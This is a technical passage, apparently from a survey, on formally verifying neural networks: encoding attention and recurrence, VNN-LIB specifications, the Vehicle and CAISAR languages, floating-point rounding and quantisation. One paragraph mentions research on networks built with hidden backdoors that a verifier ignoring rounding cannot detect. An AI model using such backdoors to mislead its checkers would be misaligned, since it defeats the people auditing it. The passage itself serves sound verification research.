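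Marabou automates part of this. Wu and colleagues list 12 kinds of non-linear constraint. Marabou can split eight of them, including ReLU, max, sign, rounding and clipping, into linear cases. It approximates the other four with bounds, which it can refine only for sigmoid and tanh. For softmax and products of two variables, it can prove some properties from the initial bounds but may leave others undecided.

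### Attention multiplies variables

In a dense layer, one factor in every product is a constant. In attention, the operation that lets a transformer combine information from different words or image patches, both factors depend on the input. The layer computes three vectors for each word: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies queries by keys to score how relevant each word is to each other word, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and uses these to average the values:

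softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. The final multiplication by V is again a product of variables. The encoding can omit softmax at the end of a classifier but not here, because the calculation uses the values of the attention weights and not only their order.

Without softmax, the layer would contain only polynomials. Z3's method for polynomials is complete, but its running time can grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables. This completeness guarantee does not extend to layers that include softmax.

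Verifiers usually enclose each product between planes, the two-variable equivalent of lines. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, give two upper planes for a product qk. If q and k both lie between −1 and 1, the planes are

qk ≤ 1 + q − k
qk ≤ 1 − q + k

At q = 1 and k = −1, the product is −1. The second plane gives −1, but the first gives 3. At q = −1 and k = 1, the product is again −1, but now the first plane gives −1 and the second gives 3. The leading earlier method always used the same plane, so its bounds can be very loose.

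The smaller of the two limits is valid everywhere, but it is no longer a plane, and keeping both alternatives for every product would make the number of cases grow exponentially. Liu and colleagues get around this by writing the combined bound with a ReLU:

qk ≤ (1 + q − k) − ReLU(2(q − k))

The verifier can now bound this ReLU from below with a line of slope α, as it would for any other ReLU. Setting α to 0 gives the first plane, setting it to 1 gives the second, and values in between give a blend of the two. With α = 0.5, the bound is qk ≤ 1. The verifier can adjust α with gradient steps, as in α-CROWN.

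They tested this on 10 sentiment classifiers, including TinyBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT. It gave tighter results than the earlier method on most of the 1,400 robustness tasks, but took somewhat longer. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also blends existing bounds, and its advantage over earlier methods grew with the depth of the network.

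Softmax remains a source of error. Many tools describe sets of values with zonotopes, which start from a centre and add independent variations in fixed directions. Winninger, Urban and Wei (2025) explain in *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation* that plain zonotopes can't capture softmax precisely. A richer version can, but calculating bounds from it normally requires a solver that takes exponential time, so they replace that step with a faster optimisation method.

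### Recurrence, branches and changing shapes

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and passes a state from each step to the next. A simple version computes

hₜ = ReLU(Wxₜ + Uhₜ₋₁ + b)

A solver needs a fixed set of variables, so a recurrent layer's loop has to be unrolled into one copy of the layer for each step. A proof for sequences of 20 steps therefore doesn't cover a sequence of 21. Tumlin and colleagues' NNV3 can, however, check a bounded range of lengths for some time-series networks. Common recurrent layers such as the LSTM are harder because they also multiply sigmoid outputs by other variables.

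Unrolling also works for a network that controls a machine. Wu and colleagues describe researchers using Marabou to look for infinite loops in a robot's navigation. The researchers joined several copies of the control network, added constraints for how each action changes the robot's state, and required the last state to equal the first. Marabou found loops that gradient-based searches missed, and some of the loops it found also occurred in the real world.

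Z3's `If` can represent a branch that depends on the input, but most verifiers are designed for a single fixed graph. One group of competition networks imitates a database index. In the original design, a first network chose which of several others to run next. Verifiers couldn't conveniently handle that switch, so the benchmark uses one larger network trained to do the whole job. The proofs therefore apply to the replacement, not the original design.

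If the number of values in a model depends on the input, the solver's list of variables isn't fixed. For example, an object detector that discards low-confidence boxes may keep three for one photograph and thirty for another. The competition's benchmark based on the YOLO object detector avoids this problem by checking the raw output, which always contains 845 boxes. At least one of them must still identify the same object with enough confidence. The proof doesn't cover any filtering that an application does afterwards.

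### How much of a framework do verifiers cover?

Daggitt (2026) reports in *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems* that PyTorch has more than 3,500 operator types. Marabou 2.0 supports 12 non-linear constraints, plus linear equations and inequalities. NNV3 lists 12 kinds of layer and six activation functions. The competition's description of auto_LiRPA lists broad groups: convolutional, pooling and recurrent layers, residual connections, transformers, and functions such as ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and sine.

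These numbers make the gap look wider than it is. Marabou's linear equations alone cover every layer in the first row of the table, and many PyTorch operators only move data around or combine simpler operations. But a count of supported operators also says little about whether the bounds are tight enough to prove anything. The competition gives better evidence. These are α,β-CROWN's results on four of the more unusual benchmarks:

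| Benchmark | What makes it difficult | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid | sine, cosine, squares, sigmoid | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| YOLO | 845 candidate boxes | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Vision transformers | attention | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | sign function | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The power-grid networks predict how to operate a grid, then calculate how far the prediction violates physical limits. The prediction uses only linear layers and ReLUs. The sines and cosines come from the physical calculation, which the designers built into the network because the original VNN-LIB format had no way to write trigonometric functions. The result shows that curved functions no longer rule out a proof, at least in networks with up to 680,000 weights and biases.

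The transformer result is harder to interpret. These models have only 68,000 to 76,000 weights and biases, two or three layers, and about 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The tasks allowed each pixel value to change by at most 1/255. The designers removed tasks that a basic method could easily prove, so 123 out of 200 understates how often verification succeeds on these models. They also removed nearly all tasks with known counterexamples, so the benchmark would rarely expose a false proof. ACT reported proofs for all 200, but it also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, so its perfect score is weak evidence that it handles attention better.

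Graph neural networks, which work on data such as road maps or electricity grids, can be simple to represent. Each node combines its neighbours' values, and if the connections are fixed, this is often just a weighted sum followed by a ReLU. Tumlin and colleagues added two such layer types, GCN and GINE, to NNV3 and used them to check predicted voltages in a standard 24-node power grid when the inputs at each node were uncertain. GINE can also take uncertain information about the connections, such as the properties of a power line. This doesn't require multiplying variables, because GINE adds that information to the neighbours' values.

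### Where language models stand

Some proofs about language cover only a small network that runs on a language model's output. In the competition's safeNLP benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into a vector, and a classifier with 30 inputs and 128 ReLUs detects, for example, when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 tasks, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. The proofs cover boxes of vectors around known sentences and their paraphrases. They don't cover the language model, so a new paraphrase could still produce a vector outside those boxes.

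Work on the transformers themselves mostly proves local robustness for small classifiers, such as those in the TinyBERT tasks above. The proofs cover changes to the vectors that represent words, not direct changes to the words. If the region of allowed vectors contains those of a word's synonyms, the proof also covers replacing the word with those synonyms, but a smaller region may not contain the vector of any other real word.

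*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks larger models. It starts with BERT-tiny, a sentiment classifier with two layers and 4.4 million weights and biases, then moves to GPT-2, which has 12 layers and 124 million. For GPT-2, it checks whether the most likely next token (a word or part of one) stays the same, out of a vocabulary of 50,257. With changes of up to 0.002, the method certified this for 20 of 50 inputs.

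These certificates aren't strict proofs, because the method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor chosen by experiment. A factor of 1.5 certified 54% of the inputs, but some of those certificates were wrong. With a factor of 2, tests on 150 GPT-2 cases found no wrong certificates, but that doesn't guarantee there are none.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) makes the problem smaller by extracting the part of a transformer that performs one narrow task. It then turns claims about that part, such as that a particular connection is necessary, into solver queries. The answers cover only a finite set of inputs for that task.

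These results are hard to extend to the language models people use, many of which are more than a thousand times larger than GPT-2. Errors from products and softmax build up with every layer, and GPU memory is limited. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divide the verifier's matrices among several GPUs, which eases the memory limit but doesn't make the bounds tighter.

Text generation adds a loop in which the model outputs a token, appends it to the input and runs again until it produces a stop token. Unrolling 100 steps requires 100 copies of the model, with a choice among tens of thousands of tokens between each copy and the next. The inputs are just as hard to cover, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ sequences of length 20, and a box around one sentence's embedding vectors contains hardly any of them.

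## How does a developer state what the network must do?

An exported model gives the verifier the network, but the developer still has to write down the requirement. For a classifier of handwritten digits and one picture x₀ of a 7, robustness fits on a line:

for every x: if ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ 0.1, then class(f(x)) = 7

In VNN-LIB 1.0, the format that verifiers have shared since 2021, the same requirement takes thousands of lines.

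### From one line to thousands

VNN-LIB 1.0 is a subset of SMT-LIB, the standard input language of Z3 and other SMT solvers, which puts each operator before its arguments. Every number that enters the network has its own variable (X_0, X_1 and so on), and so does every output (Y_0, Y_1 and so on). For the tent-shaped network y = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5), the requirement that y stays below 0.6 is short:

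```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(assert (>= X_0 -1.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (>= Y_0 0.6))
```

For an image, the file needs a declaration and two bounds for every pixel. It also has to contain the image itself, since the format can't refer to a picture in a dataset, so each new picture needs a new file. Cordeiro and colleagues give an example with 792 inputs and 10 classes that runs to "a couple of thousand lines". At three lines per input, the inputs alone take 2,376. VGGNet16, a photo classifier in the 2026 competition, has about 150,000 inputs, so it would need some 450,000 lines.

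The last line of the example is the opposite of the requirement, because a VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample. The developer has to do this negation by hand. For the picture of a 7, it takes the same form as in the Z3 script for classifiers:

```
(assert (or (>= Y_0 Y_7) (>= Y_1 Y_7) ... ))
```

A developer can easily get this wrong by writing nine separate `assert` lines, one for each wrong class. They must all hold at once, so the solver searches for an input on which every wrong class beats class 7. An unsat answer would then prove only that class 7 never comes last.

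The format also assumes a single network with one input array and one output array. To compare two networks, or two runs of the same network, developers have had to merge them into one ONNX file first. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) objects that the merged file isn't the one that runs in the product, and that merging stops solvers from sharing bounds between the copies. It also reports that VNN-LIB 1.0 never had a formal grammar, so solvers read incompatible versions of it.

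### VNN-LIB 2.0

The new version has a formal grammar, a type system and an exact definition of what each query means, all of which Roy and colleagues formalised in Agda. (Agda is a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step.) A query gives the VNN-LIB version, declares one or more networks, and then lists assertions. A declaration looks like this:

```
(declare-network digits
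  (declare-input image float32 [1,28,28])
  (declare-hidden features float32 [1,128] "relu_1")
  (declare-output scores float32 [1,10]))
```

Each array now has a name, a number type and a shape, and `scores[0,7]` is the score for class 7. The `declare-hidden` line lets assertions use values inside the network, here the 128 outputs of the hidden layer named `relu_1` in the ONNX file. The other names don't have to match the ONNX file. The developer specifies the ONNX file for `digits` when starting the verifier, so the same query works after retraining or a new export unless it refers to a hidden layer whose name has changed.

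The types rule out some mistakes. For example, a tool must reject a comparison between a `float32` and an `int32`, or the constant 0.5 where the network takes integers. A special type, `real`, lets the verifier treat the network's arithmetic as exact. Many verifiers do this anyway, although rounding can make their results wrong for the network that actually runs.

The robustness file is still long in VNN-LIB 2.0. One declaration replaces hundreds, but the assertions compare individual numbers, so 792 inputs need 1,584 bounds. The developer also still has to negate the requirement.

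### Requirements that compare two runs

The largest gain is that a query can contain several networks. Suppose a larger x should never give a smaller y. This is called monotonicity, and it's a statement about two inputs at once:

for all a and c: if a ≤ c, then f(a) ≤ f(c)

The query therefore needs two copies of the network. For the tent-shaped network, the part after the version line is:

```
(declare-network f
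  (declare-input A real [1,1])
  (declare-output B real [1,1]))

(declare-network f_copy
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input C real [1,1])
  (declare-output D real [1,1]))

(assert (>= A[0,0] -1.0))
(assert (<= C[0,0] 1.0))
(assert (<= A[0,0] C[0,0]))
(assert (> B[0,0] D[0,0]))
```

The first three assertions place both inputs between −1 and 1, with A no larger than C. The last negates the requirement. The answer is sat because the output falls as the input rises past 0.5. For instance, A = 0.5 and C = 1 give outputs of 0.5 and 0. If we lower the upper limit on C to 0.5, only the flat and rising parts of the function remain, and the answer is unsat.

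The `equal-to` line marks both declarations as the same file, so the solver can reuse results about one copy for the other. But reuse alone isn't enough to prove monotonicity. For inputs between −1 and 0.5, each output lies between 0 and 0.5. Those ranges allow B to be 0.5 and D to be 0, so the solver must also track how the copies relate to each other.

`isomorphic-to` is for networks with the same structure and different weights, such as a model before and after retraining. A developer can use it to ask whether the two networks' outputs ever differ by more than a set amount.

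Two copies of the network can also express global robustness, in which any two inputs that are close together must get the same class. No useful classifier meets this everywhere, because inputs on either side of a boundary between classes can be arbitrarily close together. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a weaker version that allows the class to change near a boundary, where the network's confidence is low.

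Tools quickly added at least partial support for the new format. Ladner and colleagues report that all 24 benchmarks in the 2026 competition's main track came in both versions. In the extended track, four of the six benchmarks existed only in 2.0, including one on monotonicity and one on isomorphic networks, both based on ACAS Xu. When a 2.0 file contained a construct that a tool didn't support, the tool used the 1.0 file if there was one. SobolBox accepts only 1.0. The organisers hope to use only 2.0 next year.

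Six of the 13 tools earned points in the extended track. α,β-CROWN got the maximum of 600, so no tool beat it on any of the six benchmarks. CORA entered only the two ACAS Xu comparisons in that track and got 158 of a possible 200 points. Points are relative to the best tool on each benchmark, so they don't show how many tasks any tool solved. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, came third. Its developers attribute this result to a method that tracks relations between inputs and networks, which the monotonicity example also requires.

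### The same property in three higher-level languages

Three projects let developers write "for every" directly and leave the negation and the thousands of lines to a program.

DNNP is the requirement language of DNNV, the tool that translates one problem for many verifiers. It is part of Python. Adapted from Shriver and colleagues, the core of a robustness requirement is:

```python
Forall(x_, Implies(
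    (image - eps) < x_ < (image + eps),
    argmax(N(x_)) == argmax(N(image))))
```

CAISAR uses WhyML, the language of an established platform for verifying ordinary programs. Here `->` means "implies", and `advises` is a separate definition which says that the network `m` gives the label the highest score:

```
forall x: FeatureVector.t.
  has_length x (length image) ->
  FeatureVector.valid f_bounds x ->
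  let change = x - image in
  bounded_by_epsilon change eps ->
  advises l_bounds m x label
```

Vehicle has a language of its own:

```
robust image label = forall change .
  boundedByEpsilon change and validImage (image + change) =>
    advises (image + change) label
```

The DNNP version requires the network to give each nearby image the same answer it gives the original, while the other two require the answer to match the label in the dataset. A network that mistakes a 7 for a 1, and does the same for every nearby image, meets DNNP's requirement but not the other two.

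| | DNNP | CAISAR | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvers | 13 verifiers | 9, including α,β-CROWN, Marabou and Z3 | Marabou; VNN-LIB 2.0 queries |
| Data | anything Python can load | CSV files | datasets named in the specification |
| Array sizes | no types | conditions such as `has_length` | part of the type |
| Other output | none | none | training losses, code for proof assistants |

DNNP's advantage is that a specification can import the same code that loaded and scaled the training data. But according to *Vehicle* (2022), its lack of types and dependence on Python's behaviour would make it hard to connect to a proof assistant. Cordeiro and colleagues also say that DNNP lacks quantifiers, but the `Forall` above is one. DNNV has had no release since 2022, so DNNP is now mainly of interest as a design.

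CAISAR's main strength is handling requirements that involve several networks, even with verifiers that accept only one. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) explains that it does this by moving part of the requirement into the network. For monotonicity, this would mean building a network that takes a and c and outputs f(c) − f(a). The verifier then only has to show that this output is never negative.

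Verifiers can't always prove a requirement that a developer can state. When Alberti and colleagues tried a requirement on two networks in sequence, the verifiers PyRAT and nnenum both timed out after an hour. A requirement that two networks differ by at most 0.125 timed out on every solver they tried. CAISAR's rewriting also handles arrays one number at a time, although verifiers work best on whole arrays. It can't handle arrays of unknown size or requirements that alternate between "for every" and "there is", such as "for every position of the car, there is a safe steering angle".

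Vehicle has the same restriction on alternating quantifiers and accepts only linear constraints. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024) stress in *Vehicle* that the tool can't prove anything that Marabou can't. When Vehicle rejects a specification, it reports which part caused the problem, which helps because some specifications exceed 300 lines. Its types are dependent, meaning they can contain values. Like StarChild's, they include array sizes, so Vehicle reports a size mismatch before verification starts.

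Unlike the other tools, Vehicle can also use the specification for training. It turns the logical formula into a number that measures how far the network is from meeting it. In one scheme that Daggitt describes, 0 means true and 1 means false. If A and B have the values a and b, "A or B" becomes ab, which is 0 if either value is 0, and "A and B" becomes a + b − ab, which is 0 only if both are. Training can then reduce this number along with the ordinary error. This doesn't guarantee that the finished network meets the requirement, so the developer still has to run the verifier.

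### Metres outside, scaled numbers inside

People state requirements in metres, feet or words, but a network receives scaled numbers. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues use the term *embedding gap* for the lack of a practical way to connect proofs about the original quantities or words with proofs about the scaled numbers. Their example is a car on a straight road in a crosswind.

The road is 6 metres wide, so the car has to stay within 3 metres of the centre. In each time step, the wind speed changes by at most 1, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25. A network receives the current sensor reading s and the previous reading p, and outputs a change in the car's sideways velocity. The goal is to prove that the car never leaves the road.

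A bit of algebra shows what the network has to do. In each step, the position changes by the velocity plus the wind speed. If the network's output were exactly p − 2s, the earlier positions would cancel out of the formula for the next position. All that would remain is the change in the wind (at most 1), twice the latest sensor error (at most 0.5) and the previous sensor error (at most 0.25). These add up to at most 1.75. That leaves 1.25 before the car reaches the edge, so the network's output can differ from p − 2s by anything less than 1.25:

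for all s and p from −3.25 to 3.25: −1.25 < f(s, p) + 2s − p < 1.25

The readings can reach 3.25 because the car may be 3 metres from the centre and the sensor may add 0.25. The same argument applies at every step, so it covers a journey of any length, unlike a proof that unrolls a fixed number of steps.

But the network wasn't trained on metres. The training code mapped readings from −4 to 4 onto the range from 0 to 1. In Vehicle, the developer writes this down as part of the specification and keeps the requirement itself in metres:

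```
normalise x = foreach i . (x ! i + 4) / 8

safeChange x =
  -1.25 < controller (normalise x) ! 0 + 2 * (x ! 0) - (x ! 1) < 1.25
```

Here `!` picks an element from an array, so `x ! 0` is the current sensor reading and `x ! 1` is the previous one. Vehicle compiles the specification into two queries for Marabou, one for each way to break the requirement. Both contain the same limits on the scaled inputs:

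0.09375 ≤ x₀ ≤ 0.90625
0.09375 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.90625

The first query adds 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ ≤ 2.75, and the second adds −16x₀ + 8x₁ − y₀ ≤ −5.25. The controller is safe if both are unsat.

You can check these numbers by undoing the scaling. Since s = 8x₀ − 4 and p = 8x₁ − 4, the expression f(s, p) + 2s − p becomes y₀ + 16x₀ − 8x₁ − 4. It is too low when it is at most −1.25, which means y₀ + 16x₀ − 8x₁ ≤ 2.75. The second query comes from the upper limit in the same way. An engineer could easily overlook a wrong digit in 0.90625, but would probably notice a wrong road width in the specification. In Daggitt's words, "nobody wants to write these by hand!" If Marabou finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back into metres.

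Vehicle then exports the result to a proof assistant, where the developer combines it with the proof about the car and the wind. At first this worked only with Agda. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, add Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, and repeat the car proof in all four. They also prove that a medical device with a neural controller stays safe indefinitely, this time using a model with continuous time. The proof assistant has no access to the inside of the network, so the proof relies on Vehicle's result being correct. In Agda and Rocq, Vehicle also checks whether the network file has changed since verification, so the old proof can't be reused for a retrained network.

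CAISAR can now solve at least part of the embedding gap, although Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues say that neither it nor DNNV does. In the revised ACAS Xu example, Alberti and colleagues had CAISAR build the scaling into the network. The effect on speed depended on the verifier. PyRAT settled six of the ten requirements in scaled units but only two in the original units, and timed out on the rest. nnenum took about as long as before on most requirements, but crashed on three because of a known bug.

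Scaling is easy to handle because it can be undone. Cordeiro and colleagues give a harder example, a yes-or-no input that the network receives as 0 or 1. Allowing only those two values forces the verifier to split cases, which takes a lot of computation when there are many such inputs. Developers therefore usually allow everything from 0 to 1, and the verifier may return a counterexample at 0.97, which is neither yes nor no.

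Requirements for text are even harder to state. Each requirement in the safeNLP benchmark is about a box around the vectors for variants of one sentence. People can't interpret a limit on one coordinate of that box as a statement about English, so they can't review the requirement the way an engineer can review a road width.

### When nobody can write the requirement

Each of the two inputs to the car's controller means something by itself, unlike a single pixel in an image. To require that a network recognises pedestrians, a developer would need a formula for "this picture contains a pedestrian", and no such formula exists.

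Even the set of relevant pictures has no definition. Most arrays of pixels are noise that no camera would produce, and it doesn't matter what the network does with them. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that developers usually approximate realistic inputs with small regions around the training examples. A person has labelled each example, and the specification assumes that the label stays correct throughout the region.

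That assumption is safe only if the regions are small, and small regions leave out most of the changes that occur in the real world. If the camera moves enough to shift the picture sideways by one pixel, some pixels where a dark coat meets a bright wall change from nearly black to nearly white. The new picture looks the same to us, but it is far outside a region that allows each pixel to change by at most a tenth.

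Some benchmarks try to describe more natural changes. MetaRoom, which tests object recognition indoors, uses the range of values that each pixel takes as the camera moves. But the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. Another benchmark puts a second network in front of the classifier to generate slanted versions of a digit. This change is more realistic, but the specification is only as accurate as the second trained network's imitation of it.

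Proofs of this kind cover almost none of the pictures that a deployed system will see, and the failures people worry about, such as bad weather or an unfamiliar vehicle, lie outside the regions they cover. Training a network to be provable can also make it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give figures for image classifiers trained this way on CIFAR-10. A network trained for pixel changes of up to 2/255 classified 83.5% of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 66.0%. For a network trained for changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

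Robustness has the advantage, as Alberti and colleagues point out, of being well defined for any classifier, even when nobody can say in general what the right answer should look like. It also gives a fair way to compare networks, because a proof doesn't depend on how good the attacker was. A counterexample is useful however narrow the region. If an invisible change makes the network miss a pedestrian, the network has a fault even if the rest of the requirement is incomplete.

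The argument for proofs is much stronger when the inputs are few and have units, as with the car, because a proof about the network can then become part of a proof about the whole system. Requirements that compare two runs also help, because the developer doesn't have to define the correct output. For example, a bank can require that a higher income never lowers an applicant's credit score, and the proof can cover every possible applicant. No similar rule is known for detecting pedestrians. For a vision system, a robustness proof is therefore more useful for comparing candidate networks than as evidence that the system is safe on the road.

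## When can a verdict of "verified" be wrong?

A robustness proof for a vision system says nothing about most of the pictures a camera will take. It can also be wrong about the inputs it does cover. Most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but the deployed model computes with rounded ones, so a requirement can hold for the first and fail for the second. Verifiers are also large programs, and large programs have bugs. (Export faults are a separate cause, and comparing the exported file with the original model catches many of them.)

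### Rounding and the order of addition

TensorFlow and PyTorch normally use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. Around 100 million, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 8 apart, so the order of addition can change a sum:

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1
100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 0

The bracket in the second line should equal −99,999,999. No 32-bit floating-point number has that value, so the computer rounds it to −100,000,000. If a neuron adds these three numbers and its output has to be at least 0.5, the first order meets the requirement and the second breaks it. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic gets 1 for both orders and reports the requirement as proved.

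Z3 can search for examples like this, because it supports floating-point numbers as well as reals:

```python
from z3 import FPs, Float32, Solver, fpNEQ

a, b, c = FPs("a b c", Float32())
s = Solver()
for v in (a, b, c):
    s.add(v >= -1.0, v <= 1.0)
s.add(fpNEQ((a + b) + c, a + (b + c)))
print(s.check())
```

The answer is sat, so the problem doesn't depend on huge numbers. With real variables and an ordinary `!=`, the answer is unsat.

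Rounding can also break a property that seems too obvious to check. In exact arithmetic, the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x grows. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives a pair of inputs for which the 32-bit version does decrease. The output is 0.9375 at x = 15 and about 0.93749994 at x ≈ 15.0000029. Adding 1 to the second input gives 16.0000029, which the computer has to round up because 32-bit numbers are twice as far apart just above 16 as just below it. The denominator therefore grows by a larger proportion than the numerator, and the output falls.

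These errors are tiny, and a requirement that holds by a wide margin will normally still hold despite them. The danger is greatest when the margin is small or when somebody tries to exploit the rounding. Cordeiro and colleagues describe how Jia and Rinard used a search algorithm to show that properties a verifier has proved over the real numbers can fail in floating-point arithmetic. They also describe how Zombori and colleagues built networks with hidden backdoors that a verifier can't detect if it ignores rounding. The second result matters most to anyone who verifies a model from a supplier they don't trust, since a network designed to mislead a verifier may not behave like an ordinary one.

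Manino and colleagues also give a rough idea of how often the problem affects ordinary networks. They translated two benchmarks from the 2022 verification competition into C and reran the known counterexamples. Of 208 properties with a counterexample, 206 still failed in the C version. For the other two, about 1%, none of the 11 counterexamples that verifiers had found still violated the property. This figure covers only sat answers. Nobody can rerun an unsat answer this way, so the share of proofs that rounding invalidates is harder to measure.

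### One ONNX file, many computations

It would help the verifier to know exactly which operations the device performs and in which order, but an ONNX file doesn't contain that information. It may specify a convolution, for example, but not how to compute it. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a study in which GPU software switched between four methods: a plain loop, matrix multiplication, the Winograd algorithm and Fourier transforms. All four give the same result in exact arithmetic but slightly different results in floating point. PyTorch and Keras let developers fix the choice of method, but ONNX Runtime doesn't.

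GPUs cause further differences because they divide a long sum among many threads, which can change the order of addition. Compilers and runtimes also fuse layers. When they merge batch normalisation into the preceding convolution, they multiply the two sets of constants in advance and round the products, so the fused model uses slightly different weights from the original.

Results also vary because standard mathematical libraries approximate functions such as the exponential in different ways. In 32-bit arithmetic, a direct implementation of softmax fails on a score of 100 because e¹⁰⁰ is too large to represent. Libraries can avoid this by first subtracting the largest score from all the scores, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. A proof over the reals applies equally to both versions, even though the direct one can fail.

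ONNX's documentation does not fully specify even the intended mathematics. Cordeiro and colleagues note that it describes convolution in one sentence and refers readers to NumPy, PyTorch or TensorFlow for details of some other operators. In 2024, a working group began to define a stricter version for safety-related systems, but Roy and colleagues report that it still had no release date in 2026. VNN-LIB 2.0's `real` type at least makes the assumption of exact arithmetic explicit in the query.

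### Allowing for rounding

The simplest way to allow for rounding error is to leave a margin by proving a stricter bound than the one required. The tent-shaped network y = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5) never exceeds 0.5 for x between −1 and 1. Rounding changes its output by roughly a ten-millionth, so a proof that y is at most 0.5 also shows that the running model stays below 0.6, whatever order the device adds in. For a deep network, however, a guaranteed limit on the total rounding error can be much larger than the error that actually occurs, and it may exceed the margin if the margin is small.

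Most verifiers calculate their bounds in floating point, so they can make rounding errors too. They can account for these errors by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. In the second sum above, the verifier would replace −99,999,999 with the range from −100,000,000 to −99,999,992, giving a total between 0 and 8. This range contains both the exact answer, 1, and the computer's answer, 0. But if the verifier adds in the first order, nothing needs rounding and the range is just 1, which excludes the 0 that a device would get with the second order. Careful rounding therefore covers the device's computation only if the verifier uses the same order as the device or widens its range to allow for other orders.

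PyRAT came third in the 2026 competition. Its developers say that it accounts for rounding errors, maintaining "floating-point soundness on CPU" (Ladner and colleagues). They don't say this about GPUs, which PyRAT uses for larger networks, and they chose a machine with a GPU for the competition.

The most direct approach is to give the solver the exact floating-point operations, as in the Z3 script above. Z3 handles them as bit-vectors, fixed-length strings of zeros and ones, so a single multiplication can become a circuit of thousands of logical gates. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) reports that this leads to heavy computation and unpredictable timeouts, and uses real numbers instead. However, the Johns Hopkins team that built Lantern found floating point faster than Z3's exact fractions on small networks. With either encoding,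 Z3 can only handle networks much smaller than those specialised verifiers can.

### Quantised networks

Phones and microcontrollers often run quantised networks, which use small integers, usually 8-bit, instead of floating-point numbers. Unlike floating-point addition, integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as the numbers stay within range. But quantising changes the network, often by far more than floating-point rounding does.

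A proof about a network may not hold after the network is quantised. Suppose we store the values in the tent-shaped network in steps of 0.3. The bias of −0.5 rounds to −0.6, so at x = 0.6 the second ReLU is now inactive and the output is 0.6 instead of 0.4. A proof that the original network stays below 0.55 is still correct, but the quantised version exceeds that limit. Real 8-bit networks have much finer steps, but they also have many more weights to round, so the developer needs to verify the quantised network itself.

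A network with only one or two 8-bit inputs can be verified without a solver. A script can try all 256 values of one input, or all 65,536 combinations of two, and that counts as a proof. Manino and colleagues did the same for floating-point functions of one variable by testing every 32-bit number, about 4.3 billion in total. Exhaustive testing is infeasible for images, since a picture with 784 8-bit pixels has about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ variants.

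For larger inputs, researchers translate the integer operations into bit-vectors for an SMT solver, or into linear constraints over integer variables. They can sometimes use a SAT solver directly for networks whose weights and neurons each take only two possible values.

In 2021, Thomas Henzinger, Mathias Lechner and Đorđe Žikelić proved that exact verification of quantised networks is PSPACE-hard when the requirement can also refer to individual bits. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. This includes all the NP-complete problems and, most researchers believe, much harder ones. Verifying a ReLU network over the reals is only NP-complete, so this simplified problem is probably easier than the exact one, at least in the worst case. They also proposed three ways to speed up SMT-based verification, by up to a thousand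 times over earlier methods.

### Verifying the C code

A microcontroller often runs a network as plain C code, which largely fixes the order of operations. Verifiers for C have existed for decades, and many support floating-point arithmetic. Manino and colleagues tested whether these verifiers can handle neural networks.

Their benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, contains 912 C programs, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 weights and biases. Each program takes an arbitrary input, restricts it to the precondition, runs the code and calls an error function if the output breaks the postcondition. The verifier must decide whether the program can reach that call, which is possible in 462 of the programs and impossible in the other 450. The team established most of these answers independently, by construction, exhaustive testing or a working counterexample. For the properties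 that hold from the 2022 competition, they had to trust the original verifiers.

The team ran eight verifiers with their developers' own competition settings and gave each one 15 minutes of processor time per program:

| Verifier | Correct | False alarms | False proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 |
| CPAchecker | 37 | 0 | 0 |
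| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 |

On average, a tool gave the correct answer for 11% of the programs, a wrong answer for 3% and no answer for the rest. False alarms waste time, but developers can expose them by running the program on the reported input. PeSCo's ten false proofs are worse because they come with no input to test. All team members have worked on ESBMC, which did best among the tools that gave no wrong answers, though they ran it unmodified.

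Size was the main obstacle. The average tool solved 42% of the programs with a single small layer, but fewer than 10% of those in each category of complete networks. ESBMC solved 6 of the 96 tasks on networks trained to approximate a polynomial, much like Zucker's. Only CBMC solved any of the 296 reinforcement-learning tasks, whose networks have two layers of 64 to 256 neurons.

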